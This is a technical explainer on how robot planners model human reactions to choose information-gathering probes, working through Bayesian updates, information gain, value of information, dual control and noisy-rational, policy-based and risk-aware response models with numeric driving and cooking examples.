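# Human Response Models in Robot Information-Gathering Planners

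## What a probe is and how a planner works out its worth

A probing action, or probe, is an action that a robot chooses at least partly because a person's reaction to it will reveal something about that person. A self-driving car that has to change lanes can edge toward the gap and detect whether the driver behind it brakes. A robot carrying a table with someone can turn the table slightly and measure which way the person pushes. *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction* (2025), a review of physical collaboration, lists small turns like this among the ways to find out what a partner intends.

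In both cases the robot lacks a fact it cannot observe directly, such as the person's goal, their driving style or whether they are paying attention. Roboticists call this the hidden state, θ. Sometimes the robot can watch and wait, but people with different hidden states can behave identically for a long time. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) give the example of pancakes and muffins, which both start with mixing batter. A kitchen robot that only watches finds out late which one the cook is making. Their robot instead steers the work toward points where different goals call for different next actions. It inferred people's goals earlier and more accurately than the comparison methods in a cooking task and a game of hide-and-seek.

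To pick a probe, a planner (the software that chooses the robot's actions) has to predict how each kind of person would react. This prediction, called the response model, gives the probability of each human action u_H given the situation x, the robot's action u_R and the hidden state θ. Researchers build response models in several quite different ways, but the arithmetic for calculating a probe's value from one is much the same for all of them and can be followed with small numbers.

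### One nudge, two kinds of driver

This example is simplified from *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016), in which a simulated car nudged into a neighbouring lane to find out whether the driver there was attentive. The driver is either attentive or distracted, and the robot starts out giving each a probability of one half. After the robot nudges into the lane, the driver either brakes or holds speed. Braking is worth 2 units of reward more than holding speed to an attentive driver, because it avoids a crash, and 2 units less to a distracted driver, who has not noticed the car.

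The noisy-rational model, also called the Boltzmann model, turns these rewards into probabilities. An action's probability grows exponentially with its reward r_H to the person:

P(u_H | x, u_R, θ) ∝ exp(β · r_H(x, u_R, u_H, θ))

β is the rationality coefficient. At zero the person chooses at random, and as β goes to infinity they take the best action every time. With only two actions, the probability of braking depends only on β and the difference in reward, and equals 1 / (1 + exp(−β · difference)). For β = 1, the attentive driver brakes with probability 0.88 and the distracted one with probability 0.12.

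The robot's belief b is its probability distribution over θ. After a reaction, Bayes' rule gives the new belief b′:

b′(θ) = P(u_H | x, u_R, θ) · b(θ) / Σ_θ′ P(u_H | x, u_R, θ′) · b(θ′)

If the driver brakes, the robot's probability that the driver is attentive rises from 0.5 to 0.88, and if the driver holds speed, it falls to 0.12. These values match the braking probabilities only because the prior is even. A robot that started at 0.9 and then saw the driver hold speed would still put the probability at 0.55.

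Bayes' rule in this form assumes that the probe does not change θ. Sadigh and colleagues point out that it might, for example if a defensive driver turns aggressive because a robot has just cut toward them. A planner that accounts for this also needs a model of how probing changes people.

The robot uses the response model in three places. First, it has to simulate the driver's reaction before it nudges, and the model supplies the chance of braking (here 0.5, averaged over both kinds of driver). Second, it updates its belief for each simulated reaction, using the model's probabilities in Bayes' rule. Third, it has to predict how the person's behaviour will affect its task. For example, merging might be worth +10 beside an attentive driver and −20 beside a distracted one, while waiting is worth 0. These values depend on the prediction that attentive drivers will make room and distracted ones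 will not.

A designer need not use the same formula in all three places. The 2016 planner, for example, simulated a driver who always picks the best action but updated its belief as if the driver were noisy.

### How much the reaction reveals

Entropy measures how unsettled a belief is:

H(b) = −Σ_θ b(θ) · log₂ b(θ)

An even split between two possibilities has an entropy of 1 bit, and certainty has an entropy of 0. A belief of 0.88 against 0.12 has 0.53 bits. The expected information gain of a probe is the average fall in entropy that the planner expects from it:

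IG(u_R) = H(b) − Σ_{u_H} P(u_H | x, u_R) · H(b′)

For β = 1, the robot is left with 0.53 bits of uncertainty whether the driver brakes or holds speed, so the nudge gains 1 − 0.53 = 0.47 bits. The expected gain is an average over possible reactions, and a single reaction can leave the robot less certain, as happened when the robot that was 90% sure saw the driver hold speed. The average is still never negative, because under the robot's own model such surprises are rare enough for the unsurprising reactions to outweigh them.

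The gain also equals the entropy of the reaction minus the average entropy it would have if θ were known. This form is easier to use when designing probes, and *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (Wei, 2024) uses it for observations in general. A good probe has an outcome that is hard to predict now but would be easy to predict if the robot knew θ. Noise in the person's choices makes the outcome hard to predict even when θ is known. With β = 0.25, the braking probabilities are 0.62 and 0.38, and the gain drops to 0.04 bits.

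Ghose and colleagues sum the distances between the predicted action distributions for each pair of goals, instead of using entropy. With total variation as the distance, the nudge scores 0.76 for β = 1 and 0.24 for β = 0.25. Computing the sum in advance for every state takes little computation. In its basic form, the sum weights every pair of goals equally, including pairs with goals the robot has nearly ruled out.

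### What the reaction is worth

Bits are not reward. The value of information is the expected improvement in task reward from being able to act on the person's reaction. Wei takes the one-step definition from the decision theorists Howard, and Raiffa and Schlaifer. Write r(b, a) for the expected reward of the robot's next action a under belief b. Then:

VOI = Σ_{u_H} P(u_H | x, u_R) · max_a r(b′, a) − max_a r(b, a)

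The last term is the best expected reward the robot can get without seeing a reaction. Merging blind has an expected reward of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5, so the robot waits and gets 0. Now suppose it sees the reaction, with β = 1. If the driver brakes, merging has an expected reward of 0.88 × 10 − 0.12 × 20 = 6.4, so the robot merges. If the driver holds speed, the expected reward of merging is −16.4, so the robot waits. Each reaction has a probability of one half, so the nudge is worth 0.5 × 6.4 = 3.2. The robot should nudge if the total penalty for time, discomfort and risk is less than that. Learning θ with certainty would be worth 5.

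With β = 0.25, braking raises the belief only to 0.62, where merging still has an expected value of −1.3. The robot waits whether or not the driver brakes, so the nudge is worth exactly zero, even though it gains 0.04 bits of information.

| β | P(brake), attentive / distracted | Information gain (bits) | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.62 / 0.38 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 / 0.27 | 0.16 | 1.0 |
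| 1 | 0.88 / 0.12 | 0.47 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 0.98 / 0.02 | 0.87 | 4.7 |

Merging beats waiting only when the probability of an attentive driver exceeds two thirds. Plotted against that probability, the robot's best achievable reward is a line that stays at zero up to two thirds, then rises to 10. Observing the driver's reaction moves the belief to one of two points, whose average is the starting belief. Because the line never bends downward, the average of its heights at those points cannot be lower than its height at the starting belief. Laouar, Ho and Sunberg (2026) use this argument (Jensen's inequality) in *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning* to show that the value of information is never negative. It is positive only if the two points fall on either side of the bend. For β = 0.25, they are 0.38 and 0.62, both on the flat part, so the reaction has no value. Seeing the driver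 brake moves the belief past the bend only when β exceeds about 0.35.

Even a very informative probe can also be worthless when the stakes are low. Suppose merging beside a distracted driver carried a penalty of 1 instead of 20. The robot would then merge whatever the driver did. With β = 1, it would still probe and gain 0.47 bits, but the information would not change its decision. Laouar and colleagues warn that entropy alone cannot measure what information is worth, because two observations may lead to very different beliefs that still support the same decision.

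Wei proves that the advantage of using the next observation has an upper limit that grows with the square root of the information gain. For the single merging decision, the limit is about 16 when β = 1 and about 5 when β = 0.25, while the true values are 3.2 and 0. The limit guarantees that a probe that reveals nothing is worth nothing, but it is too loose to rank other probes.

The same gap between learning and benefit appears in control problems with no second person. Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, study a controller that picks an input u and measures θ times u plus noise. A larger input always sharpens the estimate of θ. But for a whole class of future-cost functions, the expected future cost is the same whatever the input, so the controller loses nothing by ignoring the information.

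### The decision problem behind the example

So far the robot has made one nudge and one decision. A car in traffic makes many, and each reaction bears on all the later ones. The standard description of such a task is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Part of the state is out of the robot's sight, each action yields an immediate reward and an observation, and the robot carries a belief from step to step. Leaving out the visible situation x and any discounting of later rewards, the best achievable reward with k steps left satisfies the Bellman equation:

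V_k(b) = max_{u_R} { r(b, u_R) + Σ_{u_H} P(u_H | b, u_R) · V_{k−1}(b′) }

The equation has no term for curiosity. A nudge maximises the right-hand side if its benefit exceeds its penalty; otherwise, the robot gets on with the task. The equation also captures the value of probes that are useful only in combination. At β = 0.25, as before, one nudge is worth zero, but the result changes if the robot can nudge again after the driver brakes at the first. The driver brakes both times in about 27% of cases, which brings the belief to 0.73, where merging is worth 1.9. The plan is therefore worth 0.5 before subtracting the penalty for nudging. A planner that looks only one reaction ahead would reject the first nudge.

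The equation is hard to solve because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. With three actions (nudge, merge, wait) and two reactions, each step can go six ways, which gives about 60 million possible histories after ten steps. A four-second horizon divided into steps of a tenth of a second would have about 10³¹. Laouar and colleagues call this the curse of history. It adds to the curse of dimensionality, in which the problem grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the state, the actions and the observations.

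Real cars also have continuous positions, speeds and steering angles, which rules out most of the remaining shortcuts. Hu and Fisac (2022) note in *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction* that even a belief that starts as a Gaussian bell curve stops being one after a single noisy-rational reaction, so no simple formula can update it. The quantities also depend on one another. Palafox, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Generalized Information Gathering Under Dynamics Uncertainty* that each predicted observation depends on a predicted state, which depends on the belief at that moment, which depends on all the earlier observations and actions. The planner therefore has to compute averages nested inside other averages.

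Designers therefore approximate, and some approximations implicitly rule out probing. QMDP, one of the simplest, scores each action as if the hidden state would become visible right afterwards. In the example, pausing a moment scores 5 (merge if the driver turns out to be attentive, wait otherwise), and nudging scores 5 minus the penalty for the nudge. So the robot pauses, but pausing never reveals whether the driver is attentive. Certainty equivalence instead makes the robot act too soon, because it treats the current best estimate as the truth. A robot that is 60% sure the driver is attentive merges, with an expected loss of 2.

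### Why a fixed sequence of actions gains nothing from a reaction

A subtler approximation, and the most common in motion planning, is to optimise one sequence of robot actions over the next few seconds all at once. Control engineers call this open-loop planning, as opposed to closed-loop planning, in which later actions depend on what happens in between.

In the example, the fixed sequence "nudge, then merge" has a value of −5, while "nudge, then wait" and "wait, then wait" each have a value of 0. If nudging carries any penalty, the best fixed sequence is "wait, then wait". The plan with a value of 3.2 is "nudge, then merge if the driver brakes and wait otherwise". It is not a fixed sequence, because its second action depends on whether the driver brakes.

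This has nothing to do with the quality of the response model. An open-loop planner can simulate both reactions correctly and update the belief correctly after each, and the nudge will still come out worthless. In the formula for the value of information, the choice of the next action sits inside the sum, so the robot may choose differently after each reaction. Fixing the sequence moves that choice outside:

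max_a Σ_{u_H} P(u_H | x, u_R) · r(b′, a) = max_a r(b, a)

The two sides are equal for every probe and every response model, because expected reward is linear in belief and the updated beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, average to the robot's starting belief.

Other examples in the literature have the same structure. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) describes a short route with an obstacle in either the left or the right passage. "Enter, then left" and "enter, then right" may each score worse than a long detour, while "enter, then take whichever is open" scores better than the detour. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of that field, the best fixed sequence in a two-step problem earns 20, while a plan that reacts to the first outcome earns a guaranteed 30.

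A car normally replans at every step, executing only the first action of its sequence before it observes again and computes a new one. *Planning for robotic exploration based on forward simulation* (2015) reports that this does at least as well as carrying out the original sequence to the end. If the driver happens to brake, the car can use that information in its next plan. But every new sequence comes from the same calculation, which assigns no value to future reactions, so the car never sacrifices anything to obtain one.

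Planners usually fix this by adding λ times the expected information gain to the task reward. "Nudge, then wait" then scores 0.47λ minus the penalty for nudging, so a large enough λ makes the robot nudge. This works even in a fixed sequence, where no later action depends on the reaction, because entropy, unlike expected reward, is a curved function of the belief, so its average over the two updated beliefs differs from its value at the starting belief.

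Wei offers some theoretical support for the repair. He derives a limit on how far an open-loop planner can fall short of the optimum, and the limit is tighter with the bonus than without it. The proof assumes that every step yields an information gain of at least 2 nats, or about 2.9 bits, but learning whether a driver is attentive or distracted yields at most 1 bit in total. The theorem also compares only worst-case limits, so it does not show that one planner performs better than the other.

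### Explicit and implicit dual control

Dual control pursues a task and reduces uncertainty at the same time. The subject dates to work by A. A. Feldbaum in 1960. Hu and Fisac say an action has a dual control effect if it can change the spread of the belief over a continuous hidden state, or the entropy of the belief over a discrete one. The nudge with β = 0.25 has a dual control effect but no value, so an action with this effect is not necessarily worth taking as a probe.

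Explicit dual control adds an information bonus to the objective. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) describes a version in which the robot maximises its task reward, computed with its current estimate of the person, plus λ times the expected fall in entropy. Dragan writes that she and her colleagues "resorted to an explicit trade-off" because POMDPs with continuous states and actions were out of reach.

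The difficulty is choosing λ, the exchange rate between bits and reward. With β = 1, a rate of 6.8 per bit makes the bonus equal to the nudge's true worth of 3.2. If the rate stays at 6.8 but β falls to 0.25, the planner credits a useless nudge with 0.3. If β is 1 again but the penalty for a bad merge falls from 20 to 1, it credits a useless nudge with the full 3.2. The right rate depends on the belief, the stakes and the options still open, so finding it means solving the problem the bonus was supposed to avoid. In *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*, Naveed, Singh and colleagues (2026) likewise object that performance is sensitive to the weight on such a bonus, and that the bonus can go on rewarding exploration that no longer helps the task. Their planner, built for uncertain drag and tyre friction rather than for people, permits an exploratory manoeuvre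 only after checking that it is safe and that its penalty stays within a preset limit.

Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu (2026) keep the bonus but make it fade in *When to Probe and When to Act*. Their planner tracks "clarity", defined as 1 / (1 + the variance of the belief), and incurs a penalty proportional to one minus clarity. As the belief sharpens, the penalty and the reason to probe both disappear. They prove that the extra task cost the planner accepts at any step to gain information is at most λ times the remaining ambiguity, plus solver error. This is a useful guarantee against endless probing, but an entropy bonus has a similar property, since no probe can remove more entropy than the belief contains. Neither bonus depends on whether the answer would change what the robot does.

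Implicit dual control approximates the Bellman equation itself, without adding a bonus for information. It keeps the later choices inside the sum, so the robot probes wherever probing improves the expected result. Hu and Fisac do this with a scenario tree that branches over a few sampled hidden states and human reactions. Each branch has its own updated belief, and the robot's later actions may differ between branches. Because the tree grows exponentially, the branching stops after a few steps, and the plan then assumes the robot will learn nothing new from the person. In the nudging example, even a tree with one branching step contains "merge if the driver brakes", so the planner finds the 3.2.

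In simulated driving, over sets of 100 trials, Hu and Fisac found that their implicit planner consistently achieved lower cost than an explicit one with a carefully tuned λ. The explicit planner also kept collisions low, but in one run it reduced its uncertainty well at the start and then missed the more efficient way past the other car. Both planners took about 0.48 seconds per step on a desktop computer, too slow for the simulation's 0.2-second steps. With three people in the scene, computing time rose to about 4 seconds. The simulated drivers came from the same game-theoretic solver that supplied the planner's response model, so the comparison tests planning with a roughly correct model and gives little evidence about real drivers.

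Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu's results suggest the opposite. In 500 simulated lane merges per method, their planner with a fading penalty succeeded 94.6% of the time, compared with 91.4% for their adaptation of Hu and Fisac's implicit planner and 86.6% for a planner with an information bonus and fixed safety constraints. The order was the same at an intersection without signals. The lead over the implicit planner is about two standard errors, and the lead over the closest competitor, a sampling-based dual controller that succeeded 92.6% of the time, is small enough to be chance. Their planner also uses wider safety margins when clarity is low, which the competitors do not, so the lead cannot be attributed to the fading penalty alone. A separate test on 2,880 runs gives clearer evidence that ignoring uncertainty hurts performance. A certainty-equivalent version of the planner succeeded 78.4%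 of the time and collided in 5.6% of runs, compared with 92.9% and 0.9% for the full version.

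## Noisy-rational models: people choose better actions more often

The nudging example simply assumed the driver's rewards and β. A designer has to estimate them from behaviour, and every predicted information gain inherits the errors of that estimate. Written out in full, the noisy-rational model is:

P(u_H | x, u_R, θ) = exp(β · r_H(x, u_R, u_H, θ)) / Σ_u exp(β · r_H(x, u_R, u, θ))

The denominator sums over every action the person could have taken, and the sum becomes an integral when actions are continuous. The robot's action u_R appears inside the reward, so the formula assumes the person knows what the robot is doing. Models in which the person responds to the robot's whole plan build on the same formula.

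### From Luce's choice rule to inverse reinforcement learning

The formula began in psychology. In 1959 R. Duncan Luce proposed an axiom of choice which implies that a person picks option o with probability v(o) / Σ v, where v is a positive number measuring how desirable each option is. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee et al., 2020) traces how this led to the model used in robotics. Setting v to the exponential of the option's reward gives the Luce–Shepard choice rule, and treating whole trajectories (sequences of actions) as the options gives the model that robots use. Under Luce's rule, the odds between two options don't depend on which other options exist, which causes problems when the options are trajectories.

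In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Ziebart, Maas and colleagues arrived at an exponential formula from a different problem, estimating a person's reward function from observed behaviour. Their method describes each trajectory by a list of features φ, such as distance travelled, and averages these over the demonstrations. Many probability distributions over trajectories reproduce those averages, and the maximum-entropy principle selects the one that assumes the least beyond them. Maximising −Σ p log p subject to the feature averages gives log p = w · φ + constant, so p is proportional to exp(w · φ). The multipliers w that enforce the averages serve as reward weights. This derivation justifies the formula as a cautious summary of data, not as a description of how people choose.

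The noisy-rational model suits Bayesian belief updates because it gives every action a nonzero probability. If a planner instead assumed that attentive drivers always brake when nudged, its belief that a driver is attentive would fall to zero the first time the driver glanced at a mirror and missed a nudge. Bayes' rule could never raise that belief again, however often the driver braked afterwards. Under the noisy-rational model with β = 1, the same lapse lowers the belief from 0.5 to 0.12, and one braking reaction restores it to 0.5.

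### Fitting the model to behaviour

Fitting the model starts with choosing features. The usual reward is a weighted sum, r_H = w_θ · φ(x, u_R, u_H), with one set of weights for each hidden state. For a driver, φ might contain progress along the road, distance to the neighbouring car and harshness of braking. Bobu and colleagues used three features when people taught a robot arm to carry a coffee mug: the distance the person cared about (such as the distance to a laptop), a second distance, and an efficiency feature computed from squared velocities. If the designer leaves out something people care about, fitting will misattribute its effects to noise or to the remaining features.

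The designer then collects behaviour and labels it with the hidden state. In a driving simulator, the labels can come from giving some participants a distracting task; otherwise, they can come from clustering. Dragan describes grouping drivers into a few styles, because a belief over all possible weights would have too many dimensions to maintain. She also warns that people behave differently when they know a robot is learning from them, as a gymnastics coach exaggerates a movement that an Olympic gymnast would simply perform. Demonstrations from people who think they are teaching are therefore a poor guide to normal driving.

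With the labelled data for one hidden state, the designer looks for the weights that make the observed actions most probable:

L(w) = Σ_i [ β w · φ_i − log Σ_u exp(β w · φ_i(u)) ]

φ_i gives the features of what the person did in case i, and φ_i(u) gives the features that choosing u would have produced. The gradient of L is β times the difference between the total observed features and the total the model expects. Gradient ascent therefore raises a feature's weight whenever people produced more of it than the model predicted, and stops when the two totals match. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, every local maximum of L is a global maximum, so gradient ascent ends at the best fit.

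With two actions, the log odds of the observed choices estimate β times the reward difference. If attentive drivers braked at 88 of 100 nudges, the estimate is ln(88/12), or about 2, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 2.6. If distracted drivers show the reverse pattern, braking as often as attentive drivers don't, the nudge's predicted information gain is between 0.28 and 0.64 bits, so a hundred labelled reactions leave the gain uncertain by more than a factor of two.

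The denominator takes the most computation. Designers can sum directly over a short list of actions, and in a small grid world they can use dynamic programming to handle all trajectories at once. A car or a seven-joint arm has a continuum of trajectories, so designers either sum over a sample of them or replace the distribution with a Gaussian, and both approximations change what the robot learns.

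### Why β and the scale of the reward come as one number

β and the reward enter the formula only as a product. Multiply all the weights by any positive number c, divide β by c, and every probability stays the same. The likelihood therefore stays the same too, and no amount of behaviour can separate a careful person with mild preferences from a careless person with strong ones. Adding a constant to the reward of every action in a situation also changes nothing, because it cancels between the top and bottom of the fraction.

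This is harmless if the designer fixes one factor and fits the other freely. Dragan, like Bobu and colleagues, writes the formula without β, which amounts to setting β to 1 and letting the weights grow or shrink. Fixing the length of the weight vector and estimating β instead gives the same probabilities and information gain.

Problems arise when a designer fixes both, for example by writing the reward by hand and choosing a round number for β. In the nudging example, with the reward difference fixed at 2, changing β from 0.25 to 2 raised the predicted gain from 0.04 to 0.87 bits. Seeing the driver brake multiplies the odds of attentiveness by 1.6 when β is 0.25 and by 55 when β is 2. Because the calculation uses no data, the designer's guess alone determines whether the probe looks pointless or nearly conclusive.

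Using the same β for all hidden states can do similar damage. Suppose attentive drivers brake 88% of the time, but distracted drivers are less consistent and brake 38% of the time. The rewards are still plus and minus 2. A designer who measures β on attentive drivers and applies it to both groups will predict that distracted drivers brake 12% of the time. The predicted information gain is 0.47 bits, but the true gain is 0.21 bits.

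A robot can re-estimate β while it watches a particular person, but only relative to the reward it assumes. In *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, Lerner (2024) replaces a constant β with a function β(s), so people can be more error-prone in some states than in others. This makes it even harder to separate β from the reward, because in a single choice, someone who finds the situation confusing and someone who hardly cares about the outcome produce the same scattered actions.

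### Continuous actions and the Laplace approximation

When the action is a braking force or a steering angle, the Laplace approximation replaces the exponential distribution with a Gaussian. Let u* be the person's best action, and let K be the curvature of the reward there, meaning minus its matrix of second derivatives. Near u*, the reward is roughly a downward-opening bowl:

r_H(u) ≈ r_H(u*) − ½ (u − u*)ᵀ K (u − u*)

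Putting this into the exponential gives a Gaussian with mean u* and covariance (βK)⁻¹. People's actions cluster around the best one, more tightly when β is large or when small deviations lose a lot of reward. Suppose an attentive driver's best response is to brake at 3 m/s², a distracted driver's is not to brake, and K = 1 for both. With β = 1, the standard deviation is 1 m/s², and a cut-off at 1.5 m/s², halfway between the two means, misclassifies 7% of drivers. With β = 0.25, the standard deviation doubles and the error rate rises to 23%.

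Hu and Fisac use the approximation to keep their planner's belief manageable. They model the person's action as a blend of basic policies, such as a focused and a distracted one, with the hidden state θ as the mixing weights. Once each basic policy is Gaussian, the blend is also Gaussian, and its mean is linear in θ. Its spread still depends on θ, so an exact Gaussian update is not possible. Their printed formula also needs a sign check before implementation, because the exponent contains −Q, which makes Q a cost, but the formula puts the mean at the maximum of Q instead of the minimum.

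The Gaussian has only one peak. If a driver might either brake hard or swerve into the next lane, the approximation keeps the better option and discards the other, even though a probe may have to distinguish the two. The approximation is also inaccurate when the best action is at a physical limit, such as full braking, because the reward is still rising at u* and the curvature there doesn't describe the spread. Hu and Fisac drop the limits on the person's controls when updating the belief and reimpose them when predicting motion.

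The same approximation helps with unfinished movements. Dragan describes inferring which object a person is reaching for before the hand arrives. In principle, the robot has to integrate over every way the reach might continue. Laplace's method approximates that integral using the best completion, where the integrand peaks. A goal then becomes less likely the more the path so far, completed in the best way, falls short of the best path to that goal from the start.

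### Near-duplicate options

Luce's rule counts each trajectory as a separate option, even though many trajectories are nearly identical. Bobu and colleagues give the example of two equally good paths around an obstacle, one on the left and one on the right. The model gives each a probability of 0.5. Adding two more paths that barely differ from the one on the right lowers the predicted chance of going left to 0.25, although nothing about the person has changed.

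A planner can create the same problem through the trajectories it samples. Suppose that, in the nudging example, it represents braking with three similar trajectories and holding speed with one. With β = 1, the predicted chance that a distracted driver brakes rises from 12% to 29%. Seeing the driver brake then raises the belief that the driver is attentive to only 0.77 instead of 0.88, and the expected information gain falls from 0.47 to 0.39 bits.

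The repair proposed by Bobu and colleagues, LESS, divides each trajectory's exponential by a measure of how many others resemble it:

P(ξ) ∝ exp(R(φ(ξ))) / ∫ s(φ(ξ), ξ′) dξ′

The similarity s between two trajectories is a bell curve in the distance between their features. An automatic procedure sets the curve's width to fit the density of the sampled trajectories. Trajectories with identical features then share the probability that a single option would have.

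Bobu and colleagues tested the prediction online with 80 people, three of whom failed an attention check. A control group chose between one left and one right path, and 47.5% went left. A second group of 37 people chose between one left path and three similar paths on the right, and 41% went left. For this group, the standard model predicted 23% and LESS predicted 47.5%. The observed 41% differed significantly from the standard model's prediction but not from that of LESS. However, the test treats the control group's 47.5% as exact, even though it comes from about 40 people. With that uncertainty included, the difference from the standard model is borderline significant. People also favoured one of the three right-hand paths, which neither model predicted.

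The consequences for inference are less clear. In simulation, across 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each kind of simulated person, each model inferred preferences best when it matched the model that had generated the behaviour. Bobu and colleagues then asked 12 people to guide a real seven-joint arm carrying a mug. They repeated the inference with ten different random samples of alternative trajectories to measure how much the results depended on the sample. In the task of keeping the mug away from a laptop, LESS gave more consistent results than the standard model with samples of 10, 30 and 100 trajectories, but the advantage disappeared at 300 and 1,000. When they pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, the standard model was more consistent. They did not have access to the participants' true preferences, so they could measure consistency but could not tell which model was right. For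 a planner that samples, it is worth rerunning the inference with fresh samples to see whether the belief changes.

### Errors that repeat

The noisy-rational model treats each mistake as independent of earlier ones. In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) give the example of someone who walks to work by route A four days in a row although route B is shorter. If the robot knows the person's goal and reward, the model still predicts route B on the fifth day, because past actions do not affect its prediction once the current state is known.

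This independence assumption exaggerates the evidence from repeated probes. Suppose 12% of attentive drivers hold speed every time they are nudged, confident that the other car will back off, and 88% of distracted drivers also hold speed every time. Seeing a driver hold speed three times then provides no more evidence than seeing it once, so the belief in attentiveness should stay at 0.12. The independent-noise model with β = 1 lowers it to 0.0025. Similarly, the earlier plan of nudging twice at β = 0.25 was worth 0.5 only because the second reaction was a new draw, and it is worth nothing if the second reaction repeats the first.

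Laidlaw and Dragan apply the exponential to policies instead of trajectories, where a policy is a rule for acting in every state. The probability of a policy π is proportional to exp(β · J(π)), where J is its expected total reward. Each observed action makes the policies that would have produced it more likely, so the model can predict a habit after observing it once. Because there are too many policies to enumerate, they train a neural network that turns a random vector of 1,000 numbers into a policy, and reward it for producing policies that are successful and varied. They then simulate 50,000 of these policies and train a second network on the results to predict the next action from the history so far.

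Researchers tested the method on recordings, each about three minutes long, of pairs of people playing *Overcooked*, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup. In all three kitchens, the standard model predicted actions no better than random guessing. The policy version did nearly as well as a model trained to imitate other players' recordings, although it had used only the game's reward and no human data in advance.

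Two details weaken the case against the standard model. First, Laidlaw and Dragan set β to 10 for both models instead of fitting it to the players. They chose 10 because it was the noisiest setting at which simulated players still earned a worthwhile score. Since β = 0 means choosing at random, a β fitted to the recordings could not have predicted them worse than random choice does. Second, most of the recorded actions were "stay", meaning the player did nothing. The standard model did better when those actions were removed, but still worse than the other two. The comparison shows that people repeat their errors, but it does not establish how much of the gap would close if β were fitted and the model allowed for pauses.

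In a further test, robots trained with the policy version consistently scored higher than robots trained with the standard model. Their partner was a simulated player that imitated human recordings, so the result has not been shown to hold with live people. Giving the robot a memory of its partner's past actions made little difference, possibly because such robots are hard to train. The memory result matters for probing because a robot without memory cannot use what a partner's reaction revealed.

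### Choices under risk

A nudge also presents the other driver with a gamble, because the car may or may not merge. The standard model assumes that people weigh the outcomes by their true probabilities. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) replace the expected reward with one from cumulative prospect theory, a model of risky choice from behavioural economics, and keep the exponential. Gains R become R^a and losses become −k(−R)^c, where a and c lie between 0 and 1 and k above 1 makes losses weigh more than gains. Probabilities pass through another curve:

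w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ = 0.6, a 5% chance weighs as much as 13%.

Kwon and colleagues asked 30 people online to imagine approaching a yellow light in a rental car. Running a red light would mean a $500 ticket, and stopping would mean a fine for returning the car late. The chance of the light turning red was either 95% or 5%, and the researchers also varied how they described the risk and how long people had to answer. Most people stopped in every condition, even when the chance was 5% and accelerating had the better expected outcome. The noisy-rational and risk-aware models were equally accurate at 95%, but the risk-aware model was much more accurate at 5%. When one option was far better than the other, people chose it 93% of the time, so they appear to depart from the better option mainly when the two are close.

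A second study used a task in which a person and a robot arm stack cups. A stable tower earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stood but collapsed 80% of the time, for an average of 21. Most of the 50 people surveyed online preferred the stable tower, and ten people in a laboratory study built it in 75% of trials. When the robot used the standard model, it kept reaching for the cup the participant wanted. With the risk-aware model, the pair finished sooner and the arm travelled less.

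With two options, the standard model gives the better one a probability of at least one half whatever the value of β, so it cannot predict that most people will choose the worse one. A different reward could make the model fit these choices, though. Someone who dreads a $500 ticket more than the loss of $500 would also stop at a 5% risk, without misjudging any probability. The studies therefore rule out the exponential formula only when the reward is points or dollars. They do not show that the probability curve is needed when the designer learns the reward from data. The risk-aware model also has more parameters, and in the online cup study Kwon and colleagues scored both models on the same choices they had fitted them to. They acknowledge that their model could overfit when data are scarce.

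### Replacing the reward with a bank of policies

Some tasks have no convenient reward function but do have recipes. A designer can then skip the reward and, for each goal g, list several policies a person might follow to reach it. Ghose and colleagues, whose kitchen robot steers the work toward revealing moments, call this list a policy bank. The response model is the average of the policies for a goal, each with equal weight:

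π̄_g(u_H | s, H) = (1/n_g) Σ_i π_g^i(u_H | s, H)

Here, s is the state of the shared task, H is the history of actions and n_g is the number of policies for g. This average goes into Bayes' rule as before, with the goal as the hidden state.

The robot looks for states where the averages for different goals disagree, as measured by the sum of pairwise distances D introduced earlier:

M(s, H) = Σ_{i<j} D(π̄_i(· | s, H), π̄_j(· | s, H))

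A state is a Critical Decision Point if M exceeds a chosen threshold. Differences between policies for the same goal do not make a state critical, since telling those policies apart would not reveal the goal. The threshold must be chosen for the number of goals because, with total variation as the distance, M can reach 6 for four goals and 435 for thirty.

To reach such a state, the planner builds a tree of alternating robot and human moves. It tries each feasible robot action and draws the person's replies from the policies for the goal it currently rates most likely. It scores the end of each branch on task progress and informativeness, takes the first step of the best branch and replans after the person replies. This is explicit dual control, and for the cooking task Ghose and colleagues chose weights of 10 for information and 1 for the task by trial. Their printed formulas minimise sums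 that count disagreement and usefulness for many goals as costs, so a planner that followed them literally would avoid both.

### The cooking and hide-and-seek experiments

In the cooking task, a person and a robot take turns preparing one of 30 dishes, and only the person knows which. The steps could be done in too many orders for the robot to look up every sequence, so Ghose and colleagues trained a network on 10,000 valid sequences per dish to estimate the goal from the actions so far. It predicted the right dish 84% of the time on held-out sequences. The planner looked four moves ahead and considered the five most common actions at each move.

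This version scores branches by the predicted change in the robot's belief, plus a "generality" score for actions that fit many dishes, instead of using M. The robot fetches a spoon or water, which many dishes need, and leaves the person to do the steps that reveal the dish. A comparison planner that used disagreement at the current state and ignored the history did much worse.

| Planner | Extra steps in simulation (average) | Smoothie, real robot | Parfait, real robot |
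|---|---|---|---|
| Belief change plus generality | 0.7 | 1 | 3 |
| Information-gain maximisation | 7.0 | 7 | 8 |
| Disagreement without history | 9.5 | 7 | 8 |
| Bayesian Delegation | 11.0 | 10 | 10 |

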